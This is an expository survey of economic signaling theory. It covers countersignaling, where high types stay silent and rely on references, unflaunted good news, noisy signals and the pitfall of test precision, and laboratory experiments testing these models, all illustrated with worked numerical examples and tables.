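Suppose an applicant is worth 400 to an employer if she is a low type, 700 if medium and 900 if high, and low and high types are equally common. Medium and high types both got good grades at school. An applicant with good grades loses nothing by mentioning them in the interview. A low type who claimed to have them might get caught, and her expected loss from this risk is at least 300. The employer will also hear from the applicant's former boss, who recommends every high type, half of the medium types and no low types.

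If the employer expects only medium types to mention their grades, he pays 700 to anyone who does. He pays a silent applicant 900 if her reference is good and 400 if it is bad. No type can then gain by changing what she does:

- A low type gets 400 by staying silent. Claiming good grades would bring her 700, less a cost of at least 300.
- A medium type gets 700 by mentioning her grades. If she kept quiet, she would get 900 or 400 with equal probability, or 650 on average.
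- A high type gets 900 by staying silent. If she mentioned her grades, the employer would take her for a medium type and pay her 700.

The high type would hide her good grades even if mentioning them brought her a separate benefit of up to 200, so saving effort isn't her only reason for staying silent. Her silence shows confidence because the same risk would be too great for a medium type.

A higher cost of signaling can lead high types to signal more. If mentioning grades cost a medium type more than 50, she would stop mentioning them. High types could then no longer distinguish themselves from medium types by staying silent, so they would have to signal. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, making an assignment harder may lead able students to complete it.

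The applicant must also choose before she knows everything the employer will learn. If she and the employer both saw the reference before the interview, it would only change the employer's prior, leaving an ordinary signaling game.

### How accurate the reference must be

Suppose the boss gives the wrong reference to a quarter of low types and a quarter of high types. A silent applicant is then worth 775 on average with a good reference and 525 with a bad one. Before the reference arrives, a silent low type can expect 587.50, a medium type 650 and a high type 712.50. The high type still slightly prefers silence to the 700 she would get by mentioning her grades. With these productivities, she prefers silence only if the boss is right about high and low types at least 72% of the time.

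The reference must also leave medium types at real risk of looking like low types. Even if the boss never misjudged the other two types, a medium type would stay silent if her chance of a good reference were above 60%.

When references are noisy, the equilibrium also depends on the mix of types. With the error rate still at 25%, it fails if low types are twice as common as high types, because a high type can then expect only 643 by staying silent, so she mentions her grades. It also fails if high types are twice as common as low types, because a medium type can then expect 714 by staying silent, so she stops mentioning hers.

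### Why it takes a middle type

With only two types, a signal that low types would never send proves that the sender is a high type. A high type can't look any better by staying silent, so her only reason to do so is to avoid the cost of signalling. Low types wouldn't signal if high types stayed silent, because the signal would then reveal them as low types. When there is also a medium type, the signal may prove only that the sender is not a low type, and a high type may be able to do better by staying silent and relying on her reference.

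### When senders can choose how much to signal

The applicant above could only mention her grades or keep quiet. If signals come in different sizes, a high type could try to outdo the medium types instead of joining the low types. Suppose each unit of the signal costs a low type 1, a medium type 0.10 and a high type 0.05, and that the reference is right about 90% of low and high types. Medium types still get good references half the time. Two of the possible equilibria are:

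| Type | Signal with full separation | Payoff | Signal with countersignaling | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 400 | 0 | 490 |
| Medium | 300 | 670 | 210 | 679 |
| High | 2,300 | 785 | 0 | 810 |

Every type does better with countersignaling. Low types gain from being grouped with high types, who also stay silent, so they have less reason to imitate medium types. Medium types can therefore signal less. High types avoid having to send a large signal. The employer learns less, though, because he can't always tell high types from low ones.

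High types have to send the same signal as low types. If they had a cheap signal of their own, the employer would pay 900 to anyone who sent it, and medium types would copy it. Medium types don't join the silent group because they might be mistaken for the low types in it.

Feltovich and colleagues prove that full separation is always an equilibrium, however good the reference is. The intuitive criterion doesn't remove this equilibrium, and it removes countersignaling only if a high type would gain by sending a signal too large for any medium type to want to send. In the example, that signal is 2,210 units and would leave her with 789.50, which is less than she gets by staying silent, so countersignaling survives. If the reference were right only 80% of the time, she would get 740 from silence and 793 from breaking away, so countersignaling would fail the intuitive criterion, though it would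 still be a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this example, the countersignaling equilibrium exists when the reference is right at least 71% of the time, and it survives the intuitive criterion when the reference is right at least about 87% of the time.

An earlier version of the paper, *Too Cool for School?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 1998), proves that the same condition applies under D1, as long as medium types signal no more than necessary. It also explains why countersignaling has no serious rival equilibrium in the interview when the employer never misjudges a high or low type. Suppose medium and high types both mention their grades. A medium type then gets at least 700, and silence could bring her no more than 650 on average. Only a high type could gain from silence, so under the intuitive criterion the employer must conclude that a silent applicant with a good reference is a high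 type. High types then stop mentioning their grades, and the equilibrium fails. If low types sometimes get good references too, it survives, because an employer who expects only low types to be silent can believe that such an applicant is a low type who hasn't deviated.

In other patterns, some high types may send a large signal while others stay silent, or a fourth, even better type may signal to stand apart from the silent high types. A limit on signals, such as a top grade of A, can rule out full separation but still allow countersignaling.

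Countersignaling does not require exactly three types. Feltovich and colleagues work through a case where quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Senders between about 52 and 96 signal, and those below or above this range do not. A silent sender of quality 96 can expect the receiver to estimate her quality at about 73, higher than many of those who signal.

### Can people learn to countersignal?

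In 1995, Feltovich and colleagues tested the theory in eight sessions at the University of Pittsburgh. Each session had 16 participants, mostly undergraduates, for a total of 64 in each of the two treatments. Participants played 12 rounds after a practice round, except in one session that ran out of time after 10.

In every round, four players were high types, eight were medium and four were low. Each player learned her type, chose a good or a bad grade, and then found out whether she had passed a test. A computer played the employers and paid each player the average productivity of everyone with the same grade and test result. Players received $5 plus their earnings from one randomly chosen round, at a dollar per 100 points.

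| Type | Productivity | Cost of a good grade | Chance of passing an uninformative test | Chance of passing an informative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 900 | −25 (a bonus) | 50% | 100% |
| Medium | 700 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Low | 400 | 350 | 50% | 0% |

Each treatment has a unique equilibrium outcome. With the uninformative test, high and medium types choose good grades and low types choose bad ones. With the informative test, only medium types choose good grades. A high type gets 900 with a bad grade and would get 765, including the bonus, if she switched to a good one.

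The next table gives the share of each type that chose good grades.

| Type and test | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 10–12 | Last round | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, uninformative | 98% | 95% | 92% | 100% |
| High, informative | 98% | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Medium, uninformative | 77% | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| Medium, informative | 80% | 75% | 72% | 100% |
| Low, uninformative | 25% | 23% | 25% | 0% |
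| Low, informative | 13% | 4% | 6% | 0% |

High types behaved alike in both treatments at first, but many of those with the informative test later gave up good grades. The difference between the treatments in rounds 10 to 12 is statistically significant, and Feltovich and colleagues conclude that people can learn to countersignal. They suggest that learning was slow because a high type has little reason to be the first to switch. While the other three high types choose good grades, she gains from choosing bad grades only if at least seven of the eight medium types choose good grades, which happened in just 18 of 48 rounds. Once one high type switches, the others have more reason to follow.

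The evidence is weaker for the pattern that defines countersignaling, in which high types signal less than medium types in the same treatment. In the last three rounds, high types signaled 56% of the time and medium types 75%. This difference falls just short of significance when the analysis uses individual players (p = 0.06) and is not significant when the analysis uses whole sessions. Medium types also signaled less with the informative test than with the uninformative one, which the theory does not predict. This may be because, in equilibrium, a good grade earned them only 15 points more than a bad one with the informative test, compared with 242 points more with the uninformative one. Results also varied a lot between sessions. Over all rounds with the informative test, high types chose good grades 58% of the time in one session and 96% in another.

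Because a computer set the wages, the experiment didn't test whether employers would understand a high type's silence. It also can't show which equilibrium people would settle on when several exist. But Feltovich and colleagues deliberately made countersignaling unattractive. To countersignal, high types had to give up a bonus and choose an option called a "bad grade", yet about half of them did so by the end.

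### Good news that looks bad

Harbaugh and To find similar behavior when showing good news is free and nobody can fake it. Suppose headphone quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and sellers whose headphones have a quality of at least 40 have a certificate they can show. The shopper pays what he expects the headphones to be worth. He has also asked a friend, whose chance of having liked the headphones equals their quality, so 70% for a quality of 70.

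If no seller shows a certificate, the shopper pays 67 after a good report from his friend and 33 after a bad one. A seller of quality 40 can expect about 47, and one of quality 100 can expect 67. If the shopper assumes that anyone who shows a certificate has only just qualified for it, he would pay her 40, so no seller shows one.

D1 supports the shopper's suspicion. Among sellers with certificates, the weakest expects the least from the friend's report, so she has the most to gain by showing hers. Without the friend, all of them would expect the same price for staying silent, and the shopper would have no reason to suspect the weakest. He would value a certificate at 70, the average quality of sellers who hold one, and they would all show theirs. In costly signaling, the clue must outweigh the better types' cost advantage. They have no such advantage in this example, so even a slightly informative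 friend is enough to support silence.

Sometimes only the best sellers stay silent. Suppose the friend is harder to please, so that the chance of a good report is 6% at quality 40, 51% at quality 80 and 100% at quality 100. In one equilibrium, sellers of quality 40 to 87 show their certificates and those above 87 do not. A seller of quality 40 can expect 61 if she shows her certificate and 28 if she doesn't, while a seller of quality 100 can expect 71 if she shows it and 90 if she doesn't.

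Harbaugh and To examine which equilibria are likely to last by letting both sides adjust to what happened in the previous period. With the first friend, if sellers between 40 and 70 start out showing their certificates, shoppers respond by valuing certificates less, so sellers above 64 stop showing them. Next, those above 56 stop, then those above 44, and finally everyone. If the initial group reaches beyond 80, it grows until every qualified seller shows a certificate. With the second friend, behavior can settle at the cutoff of 87. Harbaugh and To suggest that such self-reinforcing customs may explain why German professionals traditionally use their full titles while English ones are more understated.

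### When full disclosure returns

It is always an equilibrium for every qualified seller to show her certificate. Harbaugh and To find that it becomes the only one (leaving aside mixed strategies) under any of the following conditions:

- *The standard is high enough.* In the first example, it must be above 50. Even a shopper who assumes the worst about a certificate then pays enough to make showing it worthwhile. A tougher standard can therefore lead more sellers to show that they meet it.
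- *Expectations are low enough.* If poor headphones are much more common than good ones, a certificate for a quality of 40 may already be impressive.
- *The grades are fine enough.* Suppose there is an A for a quality of at least 60 and a B for 40 to 60. Sellers with an A always show it. The shopper then knows that a silent seller is below 60, which makes a B look good by comparison, so sellers with a B show it too.

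A rule that requires disclosure, or a third party that publishes the grades, also solves the problem. Sellers then get the benefit of good news without seeming anxious to share it.

### Professors who leave out their titles

In 2004, Harbaugh and To tested the prediction about expectations on economics teachers at 26 public universities in California. All the teachers had a doctorate and a tenure-track job. Harbaugh and To checked who used "Dr.", "Professor" or "Ph.D." in their voicemail greetings, which they heard by calling offices at odd hours, and in the course outlines on their web pages.

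| | Universities with an economics doctoral program | Other universities |
|---|---|---|
| Used a title on voicemail | 6 of 128 (5%) | 33 of 121 (27%) |
| Used a title on a course outline | 1 of 124 (1%) | 29 of 70 (41%) |

Both differences are statistically significant. They fit the theory if students at the first group of universities already expect their teachers to be well qualified. Staff figures suggest they have reason to. The University of California, which runs the doctoral programs in the sample, estimated that 98% of its faculty had a doctorate or the highest degree in their field. At the other universities that reported figures, the average was 80% for full-time faculty and 25% for part-time faculty.

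A simpler explanation is that a title isn't worth mentioning where nearly everyone has one. Harbaugh and To point out, however, that some teachers avoid their titles in ways that save no effort, for example by writing "instructor" instead of "professor". But departments may just have different customs, and the data don't show whether the best teachers within a department are the ones who omit their titles.

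Restaurants offer a closer comparison between individual senders. Harbaugh and To cite a 2018 study of hygiene grades by Bederson and colleagues, which found that many restaurants with an A choose not to post it. The best of these restaurants were less likely to post their grade.

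## When the signal itself is seen through noise

In the job market with grades, employers see exactly how much schooling an applicant has, and the grade is a separate clue. But often the receiver can't see what the sender chose. For example, an employer may see only an applicant's test score, which reflects both how hard she studied and her luck.

*Equilibrium Limit Pricing* (Mirman and Matthews, 1983) studies a firm that knows more about its industry than a rival considering entry. The firm may keep its price low to make entry look unprofitable, which economists call limit pricing. A random demand shock comes after the firm has acted, so the price gives the rival only statistical evidence of what the firm knows.

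If the shock can be of any size, every price is possible whatever the firm chooses. The rival can therefore use Bayes' rule to form beliefs after any price, even an improbable one, so there are no off-path beliefs to choose. Mirman and Matthews find that the equilibrium can be unique and that it depends on the prior, unlike the separating equilibrium in Spence's model. They also give conditions under which the threat of entry leads to limit pricing, makes entry less likely and lowers the rival's expected profit.

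Noise can also benefit a firm whose price signals quality. In *Noisy Signaling in Monopoly* (Mirman, Salgueiro and Santugini, 2011), some buyers know a product's quality and the rest infer it from the price. The firm has a reason to restrict output, because a higher price leads the uninformed buyers to infer higher quality. Suppose half the buyers are informed, quality is 10, and the others initially expect 10 with a standard deviation of 2. If demand is predictable, the formulas give a profit of 18.75, compared with 25 if everyone knew the quality. If random demand shocks have a standard deviation of 1, expected profit rises to 24.3, because the uninformed buyers give the price less weight and the firm has less reason to restrict output.

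### Studying for a test

A game with two types and two levels of effort shows how the receiver, here an employer, reads a noisy signal. A third of applicants are high types. Studying raises an applicant's expected score from 0 to 10, and luck adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Getting the job adds 1 to any applicant's payoff, and studying subtracts 0.4 for a high type and 0.8 for a low type. The employer wants to hire only high types, and hiring a low type is as bad for him as rejecting a high type.

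Suppose that only high types study. The higher the score, the more likely it is that the applicant studied, so the employer hires anyone who scores above a cutoff. If studying adds e points on average and the prior for a high type is p, the cutoff is

s* = e/2 − (σ²/e) × ln[p/(1 − p)]

With even odds this is halfway between the two expected scores. With fewer high types, he asks for more. Studying raises an applicant's chance of getting the job by

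Φ(s*/σ) − Φ((s* − e)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If σ is 5, the cutoff is 6.7, and studying raises the chance from 9% to 74%. That gain of 65 percentage points is worth the effort to a high type but not to a low type, so this is an equilibrium.

In another equilibrium, nobody studies, and the employer ignores the scores and hires nobody. So noise determines what the receiver believes, but it can still leave more than one equilibrium. Jeitschko and Normann (2011), in *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*, get a unique equilibrium by assuming that high types would put in more effort than low types even if nobody were watching. If the receiver ignored the signal, each type would choose her preferred effort. Because these efforts differ, the signal would be informative and the receiver would have reason to use it.

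### When a more precise test screens worse

The next table shows what happens as the test becomes more precise. Where there are several equilibria, it gives the one with the most studying.

| Standard deviation of the error | High types who study | Low types who study | Employer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | none | 67% |
| 5 | all | none | 86% |
| 4 | all | none | 90% |
| 3 | all | 46% | 68% |
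| 2 | all | 50% | 67% |

With the noisiest test, studying can't raise anyone's chance of getting the job by more than 38 percentage points, which is too little to make even a high type study. As the error shrinks, high types start to study and the employer's decisions improve. But a more precise test also increases what low types gain from studying. At an error of 3, studying would raise their chance by 90 points if the employer expected only high types to study. Some low types therefore study too, the employer raises the cutoff from 5.6 to 7.4, and the gain falls to 80 points, which leaves low types indifferent between studying and not. At an error of 2, about half of those who get the job are low types, and the employer does almost no better than if he hired nobody.

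In *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, Si and Zhou (2026) prove a similar result for a continuous range of types. When a sender of type θ exerts effort e, it lowers her payoff by e/θ, and the receiver sees her effort plus noise. He then approves or rejects her, and without any signal he would reject everyone. In the equilibrium they focus on, senders with types above some threshold put in slightly more effort than the approval standard requires, and the rest put in none.

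In their main example, types are spread evenly from 5 to 15, and approving type θ earns the receiver θ − 11, so types below 11 are bad. The figures below come from solving their equations with double exponential noise.

| Average size of the error | Lowest type that signals | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 12.0 | 0.37 |
| 3.1 | 11.0 | 0.43 |
| 2.7 | 10.0 | 0.46 |
| 2.1 | 9.0 | 0.44 |
| 1.3 | 8.0 | 0.33 |
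| Close to 0 | 7.8 | 0.28 |

The receiver would earn 0.80 if he knew every type. If the test starts out almost perfect, adding noise first discourages the bad types nearest to 7.8 from signaling, and no bad type signals once the average error reaches 3.1. Further noise discourages good types too, and nobody signals when the average error is above about 3.7. The receiver does best with an average error of about 2.6, even though some bad types still signal at that level.

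A more precise test helps the receiver because fewer senders who made no effort pass by luck, and fewer who made an effort fail by bad luck. When the test is already very accurate, more precision reduces these errors only slightly. But each improvement still leads a few more bad types to make an effort, which raises their chance of approval from nearly zero to nearly one.

The jump occurs because the receiver can only approve or reject. Si and Zhou also consider a model in which the sender's reward rises steadily with the receiver's estimate of her type. In that model, greater precision leads every type to do a little more, and the signal always becomes more informative. They find numerically that the pitfall remains when the cost of effort is quadratic, and they expect it to occur in other settings with a limited number of responses.

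A receiver who could commit to a standard in advance would avoid the problem. He would set it high enough to deter every bad type, and his payoff would then rise with precision, approaching 0.80 in the example. Without commitment, he can't keep such a standard, because if only good types made an effort, he would want to approve a sender who fell just short, and bad types would expect this leniency. Competition can take the place of commitment. If two applicants want one job that the receiver must fill, he chooses the applicant with the higher score, and the problem disappears.

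The receiver could also commit publicly to a less precise test. If he chose the test in secret, he would always pick the most precise one, because his choice could not affect the senders' effort. Senders would expect this and choose their effort accordingly.

Once precision is high, senders as a whole prefer a more precise test because more of them get approved. Si and Zhou apply their results to discrimination between two groups that have the same range of abilities, where the test is noisier for one group. The group with the noisier test has a lower approval rate. But if both tests are precise enough that more precision would hurt the receiver, a receiver who could invite only one application would invite it from that group, because its weaker members make less effort to pass for strong ones.

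Noise can also end communication when the sender commits to her strategy. In *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch*, Munif, Varma and Lasaulce (2026) find that a sender facing a noisy channel stops conveying information once either her costs or the mismatch between her aims and the receiver's exceeds a threshold that depends on the channel.

### Letting the noise vanish

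Theorists can also use noise to choose among the equilibria of a noiseless game. They add a little noise, let it shrink to zero, and keep only the equilibria that the noisy game's solutions approach. Carlsson and Dasgupta (1997), in *Noise-proof equilibria in two-action signaling games*, call an equilibrium noise-proof if it survives a small disturbance in how the receiver perceives the signal. They prove that such an equilibrium exists when the receiver has two actions, signals lie on a continuous scale and standard monotonicity conditions hold. A strict conventional refinement leaves a continuum of equilibria in these games, but often only one of them is noise-proof.

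In Si and Zhou's example without noise, any effort from 7 to just under 15 can be the approval standard in some equilibrium, and D1 allows every standard from 7 to 11. Vanishing noise leaves only a standard of about 7.8 and the equilibrium in which nobody makes an effort, so the method need not select a single outcome.

In *Small Noise in Signaling Selects Pooling on Minimum Signal*, full separation is impossible when the noise is small but not zero, because the sender would gain by cutting her signal slightly. Without noise, the receiver could treat any shortfall as proof of a low type, but with a little noise he expects small shortfalls even from high types and has to excuse them. Full separation also fails in the studying example when the error is small, though partial separation survives because the employer raises his cutoff as low types join in.

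### When outside information improves

*Stochastic Signaling* (Truyts 2012) shows that better information about people can increase wasteful signaling. Thorstein Veblen's explanation of spending on show suggests that better information would also reduce it in some cases. He argued in 1899 that city people spent more on show than farmers because strangers had no other way to judge them.

In this model, the receiver sees a noisy version of the sender's effort and a separate clue that is either favorable or unfavorable. As with grades in the job market, the sender knows how accurate the clue is but not whether it will be favorable. Her reward rises steadily with the receiver's belief that she is a high type.

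A more accurate clue leads both types to signal more if the prior is below a threshold, and less if it is above. Truyts proved this for clues that are correct at most about 93% of the time and found no counterexample in simulations with more accurate ones.

A numerical example shows why the prior matters. Suppose a high-type sender produces a signal that is ten times more likely to come from a high type than from a low one. The table shows how many percentage points this signal adds to the receiver's belief that the sender is a high type, averaged over the clues a high type may get.

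| Prior for a high type | No clue | Clue right 80% of the time | Clue right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 31 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | 7 | 5 |

A very skeptical receiver remains doubtful even after a good signal, unless a favorable clue has already raised his opinion of the sender. A more accurate clue therefore makes the signal more valuable to the sender. If he already thinks well of her, the signal does little to improve his opinion after a favorable clue.

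Low types respond in the same direction because the receiver's average belief must equal his prior. High types gain reputation at the expense of low types, so when high types signal more, low types have more reason to imitate them. Truyts gives the example of a new product that is either a real innovation or junk. If customers expect junk, more reliable product tests can lead sellers of both kinds to advertise more.

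A more accurate clue can also leave the receiver's beliefs less accurate. It helps him directly, but it may narrow the gap between the two types' efforts, which makes their signals harder to tell apart. For example, suppose a better clue reduces the reward for signaling, and a low type's marginal cost rises very steeply with effort. The low type then cuts her effort only slightly, while a high type may cut hers a lot. Truyts shows that with normally distributed noise, this loss outweighs the direct benefit for some parameters, though the gap shrinks only for priors in an intermediate range. Daley and Green's model, where employers see schooling exactly, has a similar effect.

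### Noisy signals in the laboratory

Jeitschko and Normann tested their model on 160 participants at the University of Bonn. A "worker" chose an effort level from 25 to 65. Her favorite level t was 40 if she was a low type and 50 if high. She lost (a − t)²/2 points for choosing effort level a, and earned 100 points if a "manager" hired her. The manager earned 100 points for hiring a high type or rejecting a low one.

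In half the sessions the manager saw the exact effort, and in the other half he saw it with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The share of high types was either one-third or two-thirds, which made four treatments of 40 participants each. Participants played 40 rounds, changing partners every round and roles every five.

With noise, the manager's cutoff is

s* = (a_L + a_H)/2 − [σ²/(a_H − a_L)] × ln[p/(1 − p)]

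where a_L and a_H are the efforts of low and high types. For a worker who chooses effort a, the marginal gain from effort is

(100/σ) × φ((s* − a)/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density. This is the value of the job times the probability density of a score exactly at the cutoff, where a little more effort makes the difference. She raises her effort until the marginal gain equals the marginal cost, a − t. The first bit of extra effort costs almost nothing, so both types go beyond their favorite levels. The rarer type goes further beyond hers, because the cutoff lies closer to that type's effort.

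The next table compares predictions with averages from the last 20 rounds. In each cell the prediction comes first.

| Share of high types | Noise | Low types' effort | High types' effort | Low types hired | High types hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | no | 40.0 / 44.3 | 54.1 / 51.6 | 0% / 23% | 100% / 61% |
| One-third | yes | 42.5 / 45.2 | 55.0 / 52.8 | 6% / 27% | 83% / 61% |
| Two-thirds | no | 50.0 / 46.9 | 50.0 / 51.0 | 100% / 47% | 100% / 86% |
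| Two-thirds | yes | 48.0 / 45.7 | 54.0 / 51.5 | 49% / 57% | 88% / 83% |

Without noise, the predictions depend on refinements, which select separation when high types are the minority and pooling at 50 when they are the majority.

Several of the predicted differences appeared. Participants chose more than their favorite effort 63% of the time with noise and 48% without it, a significant difference. Low types chose an effort between 40 and 50 in 39% of cases with noise but only 6% without it. Such an effort should reveal a low type when there is no noise, but with noise the receiver might attribute it to a high type's bad luck. When high types were in the majority and there was no noise, 52% of low types and 65% of high types chose exactly 50, the pooling level.

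As in the countersignaling experiment, behavior moved toward equilibrium without reaching it. The theory predicted that the rarer type would signal more, but low types exceeded their favorite effort by more than high types did in every treatment. The ratio between the two types' extra effort did change in the predicted direction. When high types were in the minority, managers hired too many low types and too few high ones. Given how managers actually behaved, though, no type lost more than 5.6% of her expected payoff on average by choosing the wrong effort.

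The averages were closer to the theory's predictions with noise than without it. Jeitschko and Normann suggest this is because people make mistakes. The theory without noise predicts hiring rates of exactly 0% or 100%, which real managers will never match, while the theory with noise already allows for some wrong decisions. Jeitschko and Normann acknowledge that the theory with noise may therefore fit partly for the wrong reason.

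Their unique equilibrium also requires enough noise. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 5 and a third of workers were high types, the equations above would give efforts of about 40 for low types and 50 for high types, with a cutoff of about 45. But a low type could then raise her effort to 47 and get hired 97% of the time at a cost of 24.5 points, so these strategies would not be an equilibrium.

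de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Noisy signaling*, tested what happens as the amount of noise varies, using a version of Spence's model in which signaling is pure waste. With an unfavorable prior, a separating equilibrium does not exist at low levels of noise. According to an earlier version, *Noisy signaling* (2009), it reappears at intermediate and high levels, and a pooling equilibrium exists at every level.

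Participants separated at low noise anyway, and this behavior was stable. As noise increased, they tended to shift from separating to pooling, even though both were equilibria at intermediate and high noise. High types who still tried to separate spent more as noise increased, as the theory predicts. De Haan and colleagues explain the stable separation at low noise with a simple learning model in which people form beliefs from what others have done, copy others' successful choices and repeat their own.
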